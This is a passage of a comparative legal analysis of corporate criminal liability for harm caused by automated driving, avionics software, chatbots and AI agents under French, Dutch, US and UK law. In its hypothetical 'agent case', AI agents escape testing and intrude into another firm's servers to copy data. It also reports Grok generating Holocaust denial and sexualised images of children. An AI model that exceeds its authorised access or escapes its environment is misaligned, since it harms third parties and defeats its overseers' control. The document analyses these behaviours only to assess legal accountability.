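French law normally holds the driver responsible for offences committed in driving a car. According to an official summary, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021), an ordinance of April 2021 makes the vehicle's manufacturer or its agent responsible instead while an automated system has "dynamic control", meaning that it steers, brakes and monitors the road. The driver becomes responsible again after taking back control, or after failing to do so when the system signals the need.

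For deaths and injuries, the prosecution must still establish that the manufacturer was at fault, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in France*, a guide by the law firm CMS, although the ministry's wording suggests that the manufacturer is automatically liable. The guide gives the maximum fine for a death caused by ordinary negligence as 375,000 euros. If carefully tested software makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, neither the driver nor the manufacturer is guilty. It is not entirely clear from the ordinance whether the manufacturer's fault has to be that of an organ or representative, but a careful prosecutor would assume so because the ordinance relies on the Criminal Code's general definition of fault.

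For now, the rule rarely affects cases involving pedestrians because, as CMS notes, drivers may use such systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Driverless vehicles come under separate rules for transport services on predefined routes or areas, and an accredited outside body must assess their safety before they start operating. The company in the car case would need that assessment. If it withheld from the assessors the warning about people crossing in the dark, the prosecutor could allege a second fault.

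The handover from system to driver is the hardest part of the ordinance to apply fairly. A driver who does not respond to a request to take over loses the protection. But Giannini and Kwik quote the sociologist Charles Perrow on airline pilots becoming disoriented when equipment fails and several alarms suddenly call on them to take back control. French courts have spent years on a case of this kind.

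### Flight 447

An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the false readings made the autopilot disconnect, according to AirlineGeeks' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty of ‘Corporate Manslaughter’ in 2009 Crash*. The crew, now flying by hand at night, put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and did not recover.

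Investigating judges dismissed the case against both companies in 2019, but the court of appeal sent it to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them, finding that they had been imprudent but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the court of appeal convicted both of involuntary homicide and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

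In a summary of its findings, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court listed four faults by Airbus:

- The cockpit display did not explain the origin of the failure in the first seconds.
- Airbus had not yet introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall.
- It had rated the sensor failure "major" instead of "hazardous", and so kept the European regulator from ordering corrective action.
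- It had been slow to warn airlines.

Air France had trained its crews badly for this failure and had made too little use of reports from crews who had faced the same problem in 2008 and 2009.

The court called each of these a negligent fault that had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation in which the people died. Ordinary negligence was enough because the defendants were companies, whereas a manager who contributed indirectly would have been liable only for the graver fault. The published summary names no individual.

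Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash and had broken the chain of causation. The court rejected this, finding that the missing procedure would have allowed the crew to react correctly, and experts considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet. On that view, the companies' negligence had largely caused the pilots' mistakes, so those mistakes could not relieve the companies of responsibility. The defence still has a serious point about proof, because crews on earlier flights had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control. Nobody can know how these pilots would have reacted with better training, and the 2023 court treated that uncertainty as decisive.

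The convictions are not final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, and Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the families told Reuters a second full retrial was possible.

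A Paris court of first instance has since convicted another airline. On 28 September 2026 it fined the Spanish company Swiftair 225,000 euros over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. In that crash too, iced sensors misled an automatic system, which reduced engine power, and the crew did not react in time.

If the court of appeal's reasoning stands, a developer whose system hands control back to a person will find it hard to blame that person alone. A court will ask whether the system explained what had gone wrong, and whether the company had trained people to take over and learned from earlier incidents. On the same reasoning, a French prosecutor could have charged Uber over the death in Tempe, because the company had caught safety drivers using their phones and still rarely checked on them.

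### Grok and the investigation of X

French prosecutors are also testing corporate liability for what a chatbot produces. In 2025 they opened an investigation of the social network X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, then extended it to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built and X offers its users. Grok had posted Holocaust denial in French and produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request. In February 2026 police searched X's Paris office with Europol's help, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The alleged offences include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children. X denies wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a political attack.

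Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the judges to place X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation. Formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. It is not a finding of guilt, and the judges can still dismiss the case. If the suspects do not come when summoned, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

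*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, used a forthcoming book to call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. This suggests that the judges had not yet taken that step.

Holocaust denial is an offence under French press law, which generally exempts companies and holds the publisher or author responsible instead. If a court applies that exemption to Grok's posts, which no human wrote, the prosecution will need a human defendant who was responsible for publishing them.

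The images fit the ordinary rules on complicity better, because users asked for them and the company supplied the tool. Under the *Lafarge* ruling, a helper need not want the crime, so prosecutors would try to show that someone senior learned that Grok was producing illegal images and kept the function available. In January 2026, after a public outcry, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and only some days later blocked Grok from undressing real people. What X's executives knew during those days could matter more than what they expected at launch.

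### Dutch law and the slurry case

Dutch prosecutors do not have to identify an organ or representative. Since 1976, article 51 of the Dutch Criminal Code has provided that both natural and legal persons can commit offences. The article does not define when conduct counts as the company's, so the Supreme Court has set the test.

The leading judgment, from 21 October 2003, is known as *Drijfmest*, Dutch for slurry, because it concerned the spreading of liquid manure on farmland. The court held that conduct may count as a company's if that is reasonable in the circumstances. An important guide is whether the conduct took place within the company's sphere, which may be so if one or more of the following apply:

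- Someone who works for the company, as an employee or otherwise, acted or failed to act.
- The conduct fits the company's normal business.
- The conduct was useful to the company in that business.
- The company could decide whether the conduct took place, and it accepted this or similar conduct in practice.

Acceptance includes a company's failure to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct. This brings the test close to organisational fault. Dutch courts had reasoned similarly before. In 1987 a court in Leeuwarden convicted a hospital of negligent homicide after a patient died because anaesthetic equipment was wrongly connected. The hospital had kept an outdated machine in use and had supervised its maintenance poorly.

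As well as attributing the conduct to the company, the prosecutor must prove the company's mental element. A court can attribute an employee's intent to the company. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2016 that a court can also infer intent from the company's policy or from how it actually operated, so no single person needs to have had the whole guilty state of mind.

### Can software meet the Dutch criteria?

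The first circumstance does not fit software, because it refers to "someone" who works for the company. But one of the others can be enough. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent handle its customer files, and the agent sends confidential records to the wrong people. Handling files is normal business for a bank, and the bank decides whether the agent runs. If the bank ignored earlier mistakes of this kind, it "accepted" them, as the judgment uses the word.

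A court can treat the bank's decision to run the agent, and to leave it running, as the relevant conduct and the software as the means. In the same way, a farmer who opens the valve of a slurry tank spreads the slurry even though gravity moves it. The court therefore need not treat the agent as an actor, which answers the objection that the Supreme Court was deciding which human conduct belongs to a company, and that courts may not extend criminal liability to a new kind of actor by analogy.

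The analogy weakens as the agent's behaviour becomes less predictable, because the flow of slurry is easy to predict. A court can take this into account when deciding whether attribution is reasonable. Unpredictability matters even more for the mental element, which the *Drijfmest* criteria do not replace. Dutch law is therefore well suited to negligent offences involving software and much less suited to intentional ones.

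### The three cases in France and the Netherlands

In the car case, a French court would probably convict both the executive and the company. The executive caused the death only indirectly, so prosecutors would have to prove the graver fault. That would be easy, because the executive had read that the software misses people crossing in the dark and could not have been unaware of the danger. If the executive's position or delegated powers made them an organ or representative of the company, the court could convict the company for the same fault. A Dutch court could attribute the decision to postpone the fix to the company under all four circumstances. Negligent homicide in the Netherlands requires considerable carelessness, which the written warning would show.

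French prosecutors might even have acted before the accident. Deliberately exposing others to an immediate risk of death or serious injury is an offence in France, and a company can commit it. But the defendant must have broken a specific safety rule in a statute or regulation, not just a general duty to be careful.

The fines are small in both countries. The ordinary French maximum is 225,000 euros, about six minutes of the company's revenue, and the maximum for automated driving is 375,000 euros, about ten minutes. French courts can also ban a company from the activity concerned, which would be a far heavier penalty for a company that runs driverless cars. The Dutch maximum for a company that negligently causes a death is a little over 100,000 euros. Dutch courts can fine companies up to 10 per cent of annual turnover only for offences in the highest fine category, which does not include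 negligent homicide. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but it could fine this company 5 million euros.

In the second version, where the warning stopped at a team leader, the outcome depends on the French distinction between companies and individuals. The team leader is probably not a representative of the company, so their silence alone would not make it guilty. The prosecutor would argue that senior management negligently failed to set up a reliable route for safety warnings, a failure much like the finding that Air France had not learned from its crews' reports. That failure would be enough to convict the company, provided the court could identify the organ or representative responsible. The executive, who did not know about the defect, would probably not be convicted.

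A Dutch prosecutor could rely on the team leader's omission directly, because it was the conduct of someone working for the company in its normal business. The company's failure to make sure that such warnings got through would support a finding that the company itself was negligent. The team leader might have a defence that the executive would have postponed the fix anyway. That defence is weaker for the company, because it amounts to claiming that the executive, who is also part of the company, would have been careless even if the team leader had acted properly. A court should ask what would have happened if the whole company had acted properly.

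The agent case is harder in both countries, because breaking into a computer requires intent. French law does not treat conditional intent as intent, so awareness that the agents might escape again is not enough. The prosecutor would have to show that an organ or representative of the company knew the agents were inside another firm's servers and let them stay. If only a junior tester noticed, the tester may be guilty but the company would not be. The French rule can therefore favour a company in which problems don't reach senior managers when the offence is intentional, although the same failing can lead to its conviction for a negligent offence. The company's maximum fine for the unauthorised access alone would be 500,000 euros, more than twice the ordinary maximum for a negligent death.

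Dutch law accepts conditional intent but requires more than German law does. As Giannini and Kwik note, the defendant must have accepted a "considerable chance" of the result, while in Germany it is enough that a chance exists. One recorded break-in would hardly establish a considerable chance of another on any particular run. A prosecutor could point instead to the company's policy of carrying out the whole series of runs. That argument is more plausible against the company than against the tester who started one run, though a court might still consider only the intrusion charged.

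The result could have been different if the agents had damaged the files instead of copying them. Dutch law makes it an offence to negligently cause serious damage to computer data, and a prosecutor could charge the company with that offence without proving that anyone accepted the break-in.

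## Prosecuting companies in the United States

Under US federal law, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime on the job and partly for the company's benefit. A French prosecutor has to find someone senior whose fault counts as the company's, so American companies are in theory much easier to convict. But the US government seldom tries a large company, and the two cases most relevant to AI, over a Cruise robotaxi and the Boeing 737 MAX, ended in settlements about what the companies had told regulators.

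### One employee is enough

The federal rule, *respondeat superior*, goes back to *New York Central* (1909). The railway's traffic managers agreed to refund certain sugar shippers five cents of the published rate of 23 cents per hundred pounds, a rebate the Elkins Act prohibited. A jury convicted both the railway and its assistant traffic manager, and the court fined the railway $108,000. The railway argued that this punished innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that corporations handled most of the country's business, so the government could not control these abuses if it could punish only individuals.

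The Elkins Act expressly treated an employee's act as the railway's own. Lower courts later applied the same rule to federal crimes whose statutes do not mention it.

An employee can be acting within the job even while disobeying orders. In *Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local convention fund. The threat broke antitrust law. It also broke company policy and the agent's specific instructions, but an appeal court still upheld Hilton's conviction. A compliance programme is therefore not a defence in federal law, although it can be in Italy.

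The requirement of a benefit excludes few cases. The employee can act mainly out of personal ambition, and the company need not gain anything. But in 1962 an appeal court reversed the conviction of Standard Oil of Texas, whose employees had falsified records to help an outsider who was paying them.

### Adding up what employees know

*Respondeat superior* normally requires one employee with the whole guilty state of mind. In *Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal court relaxed this requirement for knowledge. A customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank did not report these withdrawals, although banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The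 appeal court agreed, reasoning that companies spread knowledge among their employees when they divide up work.

The offence also required wilfulness. The court looked for an employee who had deliberately ignored the duty, or for flagrant indifference by the bank as a whole. It did not establish wilfulness by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees. Later courts have mostly refused to combine different employees' thoughts into an intent to deceive.

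Massachusetts's highest court rejected the theory in a manslaughter case, *Life Care Centers* (2010). A nursing-home resident had left the building in her wheelchair and died after falling down the front steps. A doctor had ordered her to wear a bracelet that would have triggered an alarm, but the order had disappeared from her treatment records. Prosecutors wanted to convict the company by combining the knowledge and conduct of several employees. The court held that a company can commit manslaughter only if at least one employee has committed it.

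That is a serious limit in AI cases, where one person may know about a defect, another the release date, and a third the number of cars on the road. The theory works best when a company has a legal duty to report and the only question is whether it knew the facts.

### When a death comes under state law

Most homicides are state crimes, and many states follow the Model Penal Code's narrower rule for companies. Under that rule, a company is guilty of an offence such as manslaughter only if its board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Such an agent is an officer, or someone whose duties are so important that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. For minor violations and statutes plainly aimed at companies, the Code keeps a version of the federal rule but usually allows a defence if the responsible manager took due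 care.

States have changed who the definition covers. New York's includes people who supervise subordinates in a managerial capacity, which could cover some team leaders. Arizona's requires authority over company policy comparable to an officer's. Instead of using the Code's test, Massachusetts courts ask whether the company had given the employee enough authority over the particular business they were handling.

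Even when they can blame a senior manager, state prosecutors have had mixed results. Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto in 1978, alleging that the company knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous, but the jury acquitted it. In *Warner-Lambert* (1980), New York's highest court dismissed homicide charges over an explosion that killed six workers at a chewing-gum factory. The company's insurer had warned it about explosive dust, but the court held that the way the dust ignited was not foreseeable. The written warning in the car case is more specific than the insurer's.

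In 2020 the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its power lines, which it had poorly maintained, started a wildfire. The fine was only about $3.5 million, largely because California caps the fine for each such death at $10,000.

### Why so few companies stand trial

Federal prosecutors could charge a company over almost any crime an employee commits at work, which makes their choice of whom to charge important. Under the Justice Department's manual, they should consider how serious and widespread the wrongdoing was, whether management took part, and whether the company has offended before. They should also consider the company's compliance programme, its cooperation, the harm a conviction would do to employees, shareholders and the public, and whether punishing individuals or leaving the matter to a regulator would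 be enough.

Prosecuting a company can have severe side effects, as the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen showed. In 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and the firm lost its audit business and most of its staff. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

A deferred prosecution agreement avoids that outcome. Prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the company pays, cooperates and improves its controls, then drop it if the company has complied. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they normally file no charge in court. A company usually accepts because it could lose customers and licences if it went to trial, and because one employee's guilt is enough to convict it. Courts therefore seldom examine the evidence.

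Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted company can receive a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme. For fraud and many other economic crimes, the court starts with a base fine, often the company's gain or the victims' loss, and multiplies it according to a culpability score. The score starts at five, which gives a range of one to two times the base fine. An effective programme reduces the score by three points. If the base fine were $10 million, for example, the range would fall from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Large companies whose senior managers took part in the crime can have up to five points added, and they normally lose the three-point reduction.

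The US Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 had received the credit. Companies with good programmes may avoid conviction, so the figure does not show that such programmes are useless. Programmes probably matter much more when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company. The multiplier does not cover manslaughter, for which the court sets a fine under more general rules.

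In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases, with antitrust as the main exception. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, remedies it and cooperates fully, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially serious or widespread wrongdoing. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement and a fine reduced by up to 75 per cent. Other cooperating companies can get reductions of up to 50 per cent. Under separate guidance in place since 2024, prosecutors should also ask how a company assesses and monitors the risks of the AI it uses.

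### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The report it filed the next day described the first impact but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that morning's meetings with officials. Staff had tried to show NHTSA the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered and nobody told the officials what they had missed. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership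 and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. The offence requires intent, which Quinn Emanuel had not found. Cruise admitted the offence in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, paid a $500,000 fine, and promised to improve its safety compliance and report on it every year. Prosecutors announced no charges against individuals. Because the case never went to trial, no court had to decide whose intent made the company guilty.

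The fine was the ordinary federal maximum for a company convicted of a felony. California had hurt Cruise far more a year earlier by suspending its permit to run driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month after the agreement.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down without any command from the pilots, who could not regain control (Fortune, 2025). Boeing had not told airlines and pilots about the program.

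In January 2021 the government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the latest appeal decision, the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the government alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to MCAS. The FAA therefore had incomplete information when it decided how much training pilots needed.

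Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Of the $2.5 billion it agreed to pay, only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement (UPDATED)* gives the rest as $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families. PubKGroup reports that prosecutors required no independent monitor because they attributed the concealment to particular individuals and did not consider it pervasive.

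The government tried only one of those individuals, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. In 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told the FAA. He wrote to a colleague that he had "unknowingly" lied to the regulators. Prosecutors said he then kept quiet to spare Boeing the cost of simulator training. The defence replied that Boeing's engineers had not told Forkner about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud.

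The agreement with Boeing was two days from expiring when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. In May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, accept a monitor and spend $455 million on compliance and safety. The department put this at about 75 per cent more per year than the company had planned to spend on compliance.

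Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. One reason was that diversity policies might affect the choice of monitor, according to Fortune (2025). Another was that Boeing could have vetoed the government's candidate.

The next deal, the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), required less of Boeing, which admitted the facts and its responsibility for its employees' acts but did not plead guilty. The penalty doubled to $487.2 million, the top of the guideline range, with credit for the $243.6 million already paid. Another $444.5 million went to the families, and the agreement kept the requirement to spend $455 million on compliance and safety. Boeing could choose a compliance consultant in place of a monitor. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) commented that only a decision not to prosecute at all would have been better for a company in Boeing's position.

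O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but criticised the government's reasons for dropping it. The government had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, as one had acquitted Forkner. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor called that risk "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. He also thought the agreement did not hold Boeing accountable enough to protect passengers. But a judge can refuse a prosecutor's request to drop a case only in extreme circumstances, such as bribery or bad faith.

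O'Connor saw no conflict with Forkner's acquittal, because the pilot had blamed Boeing's corporate culture and the case against Boeing also concerned that culture. This is a persuasive account of what went wrong, but it does not fit the legal rule, because bad culture is not an offence under *respondeat superior*. The charge depended on two employees having intentionally misled the FAA, and a jury had acquitted the more senior one, Forkner, of fraud. Without the signed confession, Boeing would have had a real chance of winning at trial.

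Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to reverse the dismissal, and it refused on 31 March 2026. It held that the law on crime victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of a decision to drop a prosecution, and that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot once Boeing broke the agreement. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer protests that the same court had called that challenge premature in 2023. The court denied a rehearing and issued an amended opinion on 22 May 2026, which left Boeing without a conviction. That is the latest ruling listed in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

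MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, and engineers could say exactly why it had activated. But as with many AI systems, the people supposed to supervise it did not know what it could do, and the regulator depended on the company's account of software that had changed during development. Evidence of deception would often be weaker in an AI case, because a developer's staff may honestly not know what a trained model will do, whereas Forkner's message recorded the moment he learned how MCAS really behaved. Once tests have revealed a dangerous behaviour, however, omitting it from a report to a federal agency is much the same kind of offence as in the MCAS case.

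### Why charge the lie and not the harm?

Part of the reason is that federal manslaughter law applies only in certain places, such as military bases and American ships. It did not apply to the airliner crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, or in San Francisco, where the pedestrian survived anyway. Federal law also has no general offence of knowingly selling a dangerous car. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and its compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths. In 2015 prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from NHTSA and misleading buyers, and it paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Food and drug law is stricter and can punish a responsible corporate officer who did not know of the violation.

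Deception is also easier to prove. A false report is an offence as soon as someone files it with the required intent, whatever the software does afterwards. The prosecutor can compare the report with internal messages and need not show that a different design would have prevented an injury. In the Boeing case, O'Connor found in 2022 that the fraud had directly and proximately harmed those who died, but he was deciding whether their families had victims' rights, which did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

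Federal prosecutors charge companies over deaths when a suitable offence exists. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, BP pleaded guilty to eleven counts under an old statute on deaths aboard ships, which requires only ordinary negligence. No such federal statute covers cars or software. A company that reports a defect to a federal regulator and keeps its cars on the road may therefore have committed no federal crime, even if somebody dies, whereas a company that hides the defect risks prosecution.

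### The rule applied to the three cases

In the car case, state law governs the death. The executive who postponed the fix would normally count as a high managerial agent, so the company could be guilty of reckless manslaughter even in states that follow the Model Penal Code. Arizona's maximum fine for a company convicted of a felony is $1 million, which is less than this company's revenue for half an hour. A federal prosecutor would investigate what the company had told NHTSA. Manufacturers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. If the executive hid the warning to avoid a recall, the company could face a charge like the one against General Motors.

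A state prosecutor might still decline the case, as Arizona's did with Uber, though the evidence against this company is stronger.

In the second version, where the warning stopped at a team leader, the company probably would not be guilty of manslaughter under Arizona law. The team leader does not set company policy, and no senior manager knew enough to tolerate the danger recklessly. New York's definition might cover a team leader with real managerial authority. In Massachusetts the company could be guilty if it had put the team leader in charge of handling such warnings and the team leader's silence amounted to manslaughter. The defence that the executive would have postponed the fix anyway would also protect the company, because there would be no offence by the team leader to attribute to it.

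Federal law avoids that problem if there was also a false report. Suppose the team leader deleted the failed night-time tests from a file that NHTSA had requested, to protect the launch date. That would be a crime committed on the job and partly for the company's benefit, so the company would be guilty too, even if no executive knew, company policy forbade it and the fix might have come too late. If instead a colleague who had never heard of the warning wrote the report in good faith, the collective-knowledge theory would not be enough to convict the company. The company might "know" of the defect through the team leader, but nobody would have intended to deceive the regulator.

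Prosecutors would probably see a single dishonest team leader as evidence that the wrongdoing was not pervasive, much as they did with Boeing's pilots in 2021. If the company discovered the deletion and reported it promptly, it could avoid a charge under current policy, though a death might count as an aggravating circumstance.

Even this broad rule does not cover the agent case, because no employee intended to enter the other firm's servers. The agents cannot be treated as employees, because US law regards an AI system as property without duties of its own, as Mukherjee and Chang point out. Combining what was known by the person who recorded the first break-in and the person who started the next test may show that the company knew of the risk, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. The AI Agent Accountability Act would change that requirement.

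The result would be different if a junior tester noticed the break-in and told the agents to copy more data for the company's use. The tester would then have intended the access, and the company would be guilty even if its rules forbade what the tester did. In France, the tester's guilt would not make the company guilty.

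## Prosecuting companies in the United Kingdom

For most of the past fifty years, a large British company was guilty of a crime requiring intent or knowledge only if someone at the very top had committed it. Since 29 June 2026, a crime by any senior manager can make the company guilty. A company can also be guilty of manslaughter because of the way it was run, even if no individual is. Either route could lead to a conviction in the car case, but the agent case would probably still end without one.

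### Washing powder and the directing mind

The old rule takes its modern form from *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When a shop in Northwich ran out of the reduced-price packets, an assistant put out full-price ones, the manager failed to notice, and a customer was charged full price. The offence of giving a misleading price required no mental element, but a business had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the shop manager was another person. Only the people who directed Tesco counted as the company, and they had set up a proper system of supervision, so Tesco was not guilty.

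For offences with a mental element, this meant a prosecutor had to find a guilty person among those few. That could be easy in a small firm. In 1994 a jury convicted OLL, which ran an outdoor activity centre, of manslaughter after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Its managing director ran the business himself and had received a letter from two instructors warning about safety. But prosecutors failed in the case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in 1987, leading to 193 deaths. An official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company that operated the ferry, but the company's prosecution collapsed because there was not enough evidence against any one person senior enough for their guilt to count as the company's.

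The test could exclude even a chief executive. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged Barclays over its 2008 dealings with Qatari investors. In 2018 the High Court held that the bank's chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for those dealings, because they had no authority to complete them independently of the board. The Law Commission criticised the test's effect on governance, because a company was less likely to be convicted if it had a complicated structure and a less involved board.

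### Section 250

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Parliament adopted this test for economic crimes in 2023 and has now extended it to every offence in UK law, including those that require only negligence. The section does not cover conduct entirely abroad that would not have been an offence if the organisation itself had done it. The identification doctrine still governs most older conduct.

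A senior manager is anyone who, regardless of job title, plays a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, or in running them. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests the definition could cover regional managers, heads of divisions and senior project managers.

It is unclear how courts will measure a "substantial part" of an AI company. A safety team of forty people may be a tiny fraction of the workforce but still decide whether the main product goes on sale. A court should give more weight to that power than to the team's size.

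According to the law firm Reed Smith, the authority requirement is met if the act was of a type the manager was authorised to carry out, or that someone in that position would ordinarily carry out. The company need not have permitted the crime. A finance director who lies about the accounts meets the test because reporting on the accounts is part of the job. The outer limit is less certain, and two witnesses told Parliament that a company might become liable when a manager drives dangerously between meetings. The decisions that matter in AI cases, such as releasing software, postponing repairs and approving tests, raise less difficulty because they are ordinary parts of a senior manager's work.

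Unlike the American rule, section 250 does not require the offender to have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a company could, in theory, be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole its own money. But section 250 covers only senior managers.

*Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) emphasises that a company has no defence of reasonable procedures. It is guilty if the manager is, however good its compliance programme. Prosecutors may consider the programme when deciding whether to charge the company, and judges may consider it when setting the fine. The rule seems harsh when a manager deceives everyone else for private gain. It is easier to justify when the crime is a reckless safety decision, because the company gave that manager the power to make such decisions on its behalf.

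### No cases yet

Slaughter and May wrote in May 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the test. Red Lion Chambers, a group of barristers, knew of none in July, so the courts have not yet interpreted "senior manager" or "scope of authority". Parliament's explanatory notes give senior roles in human resources and strategic compliance as examples of senior managers.

The main guidance for prosecutors is *Corporate Prosecutions*, which the Crown Prosecution Service shares with the SFO. It advises prosecutors to use statutory tests over the identification doctrine where they can, but it describes the 2023 test rather than section 250.

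At a Red Lion Chambers discussion in July, Victoria Fitzpatrick of the SFO accepted that proving who was a senior manager would not be simple. The same job title means different things in different companies, and prosecutors may have to read as many documents as before. The participants did not expect a significant new wave of prosecutions. Some worried that campaigners would use the section to bring private prosecutions, which English law allows.

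Another reason for caution is that prosecutors can offer deferred prosecution agreements only for a list of mainly economic crimes, which Parliament did not extend in 2026. If an AI system kills someone, they must therefore either take the company to trial for the death or not prosecute it, unless they charge it instead with fraud or another listed offence, which would allow a settlement like Boeing's.

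### Section 250 still needs a guilty manager

Section 250 creates derivative liability. As Reed Smith note, the prosecution must prove the whole offence against the senior manager, including any mental element.

Suppose the head of engineering at a delivery company knows that its robots cannot detect children in heavy rain. The head of operations, who does not know this and has no reason to expect it, sends them out in a storm, and one of them kills a child. The head of engineering did not send out the robots and may not have known that anyone would. If neither manager is guilty of manslaughter, section 250 does not allow a court to convict the company by combining one manager's knowledge with the other's decision.

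The Act requires a senior manager to be an "individual", which means a human being, so an AI system cannot be one even if it plays a significant role in running a business.

### Corporate manslaughter

The failed prosecutions over Zeebrugge and a later rail crash at Southall led to the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. The offence is called corporate homicide in Scotland and corporate manslaughter in the rest of the UK. An organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of the organisation. The way senior management ran those activities must also have been a substantial element in the breach.

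The Act defines senior management in almost the same words as section 250, but it does not require any manager to have committed a crime. In the robot example, a jury could consider both managers' conduct together and ask why the company had no rule that stopped deliveries when engineering reported a danger. The jury must consider whether the company broke health and safety law, and may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the company encouraged such failures, an idea that Australian law takes further.

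Few companies have been convicted. The first, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, which had eight employees and had sent a young geologist into an unsupported trench that collapsed. Most of the companies convicted since have been small or medium-sized, probably partly because of the senior management requirement. In a large company, the worst mistakes may occur several levels below senior management.

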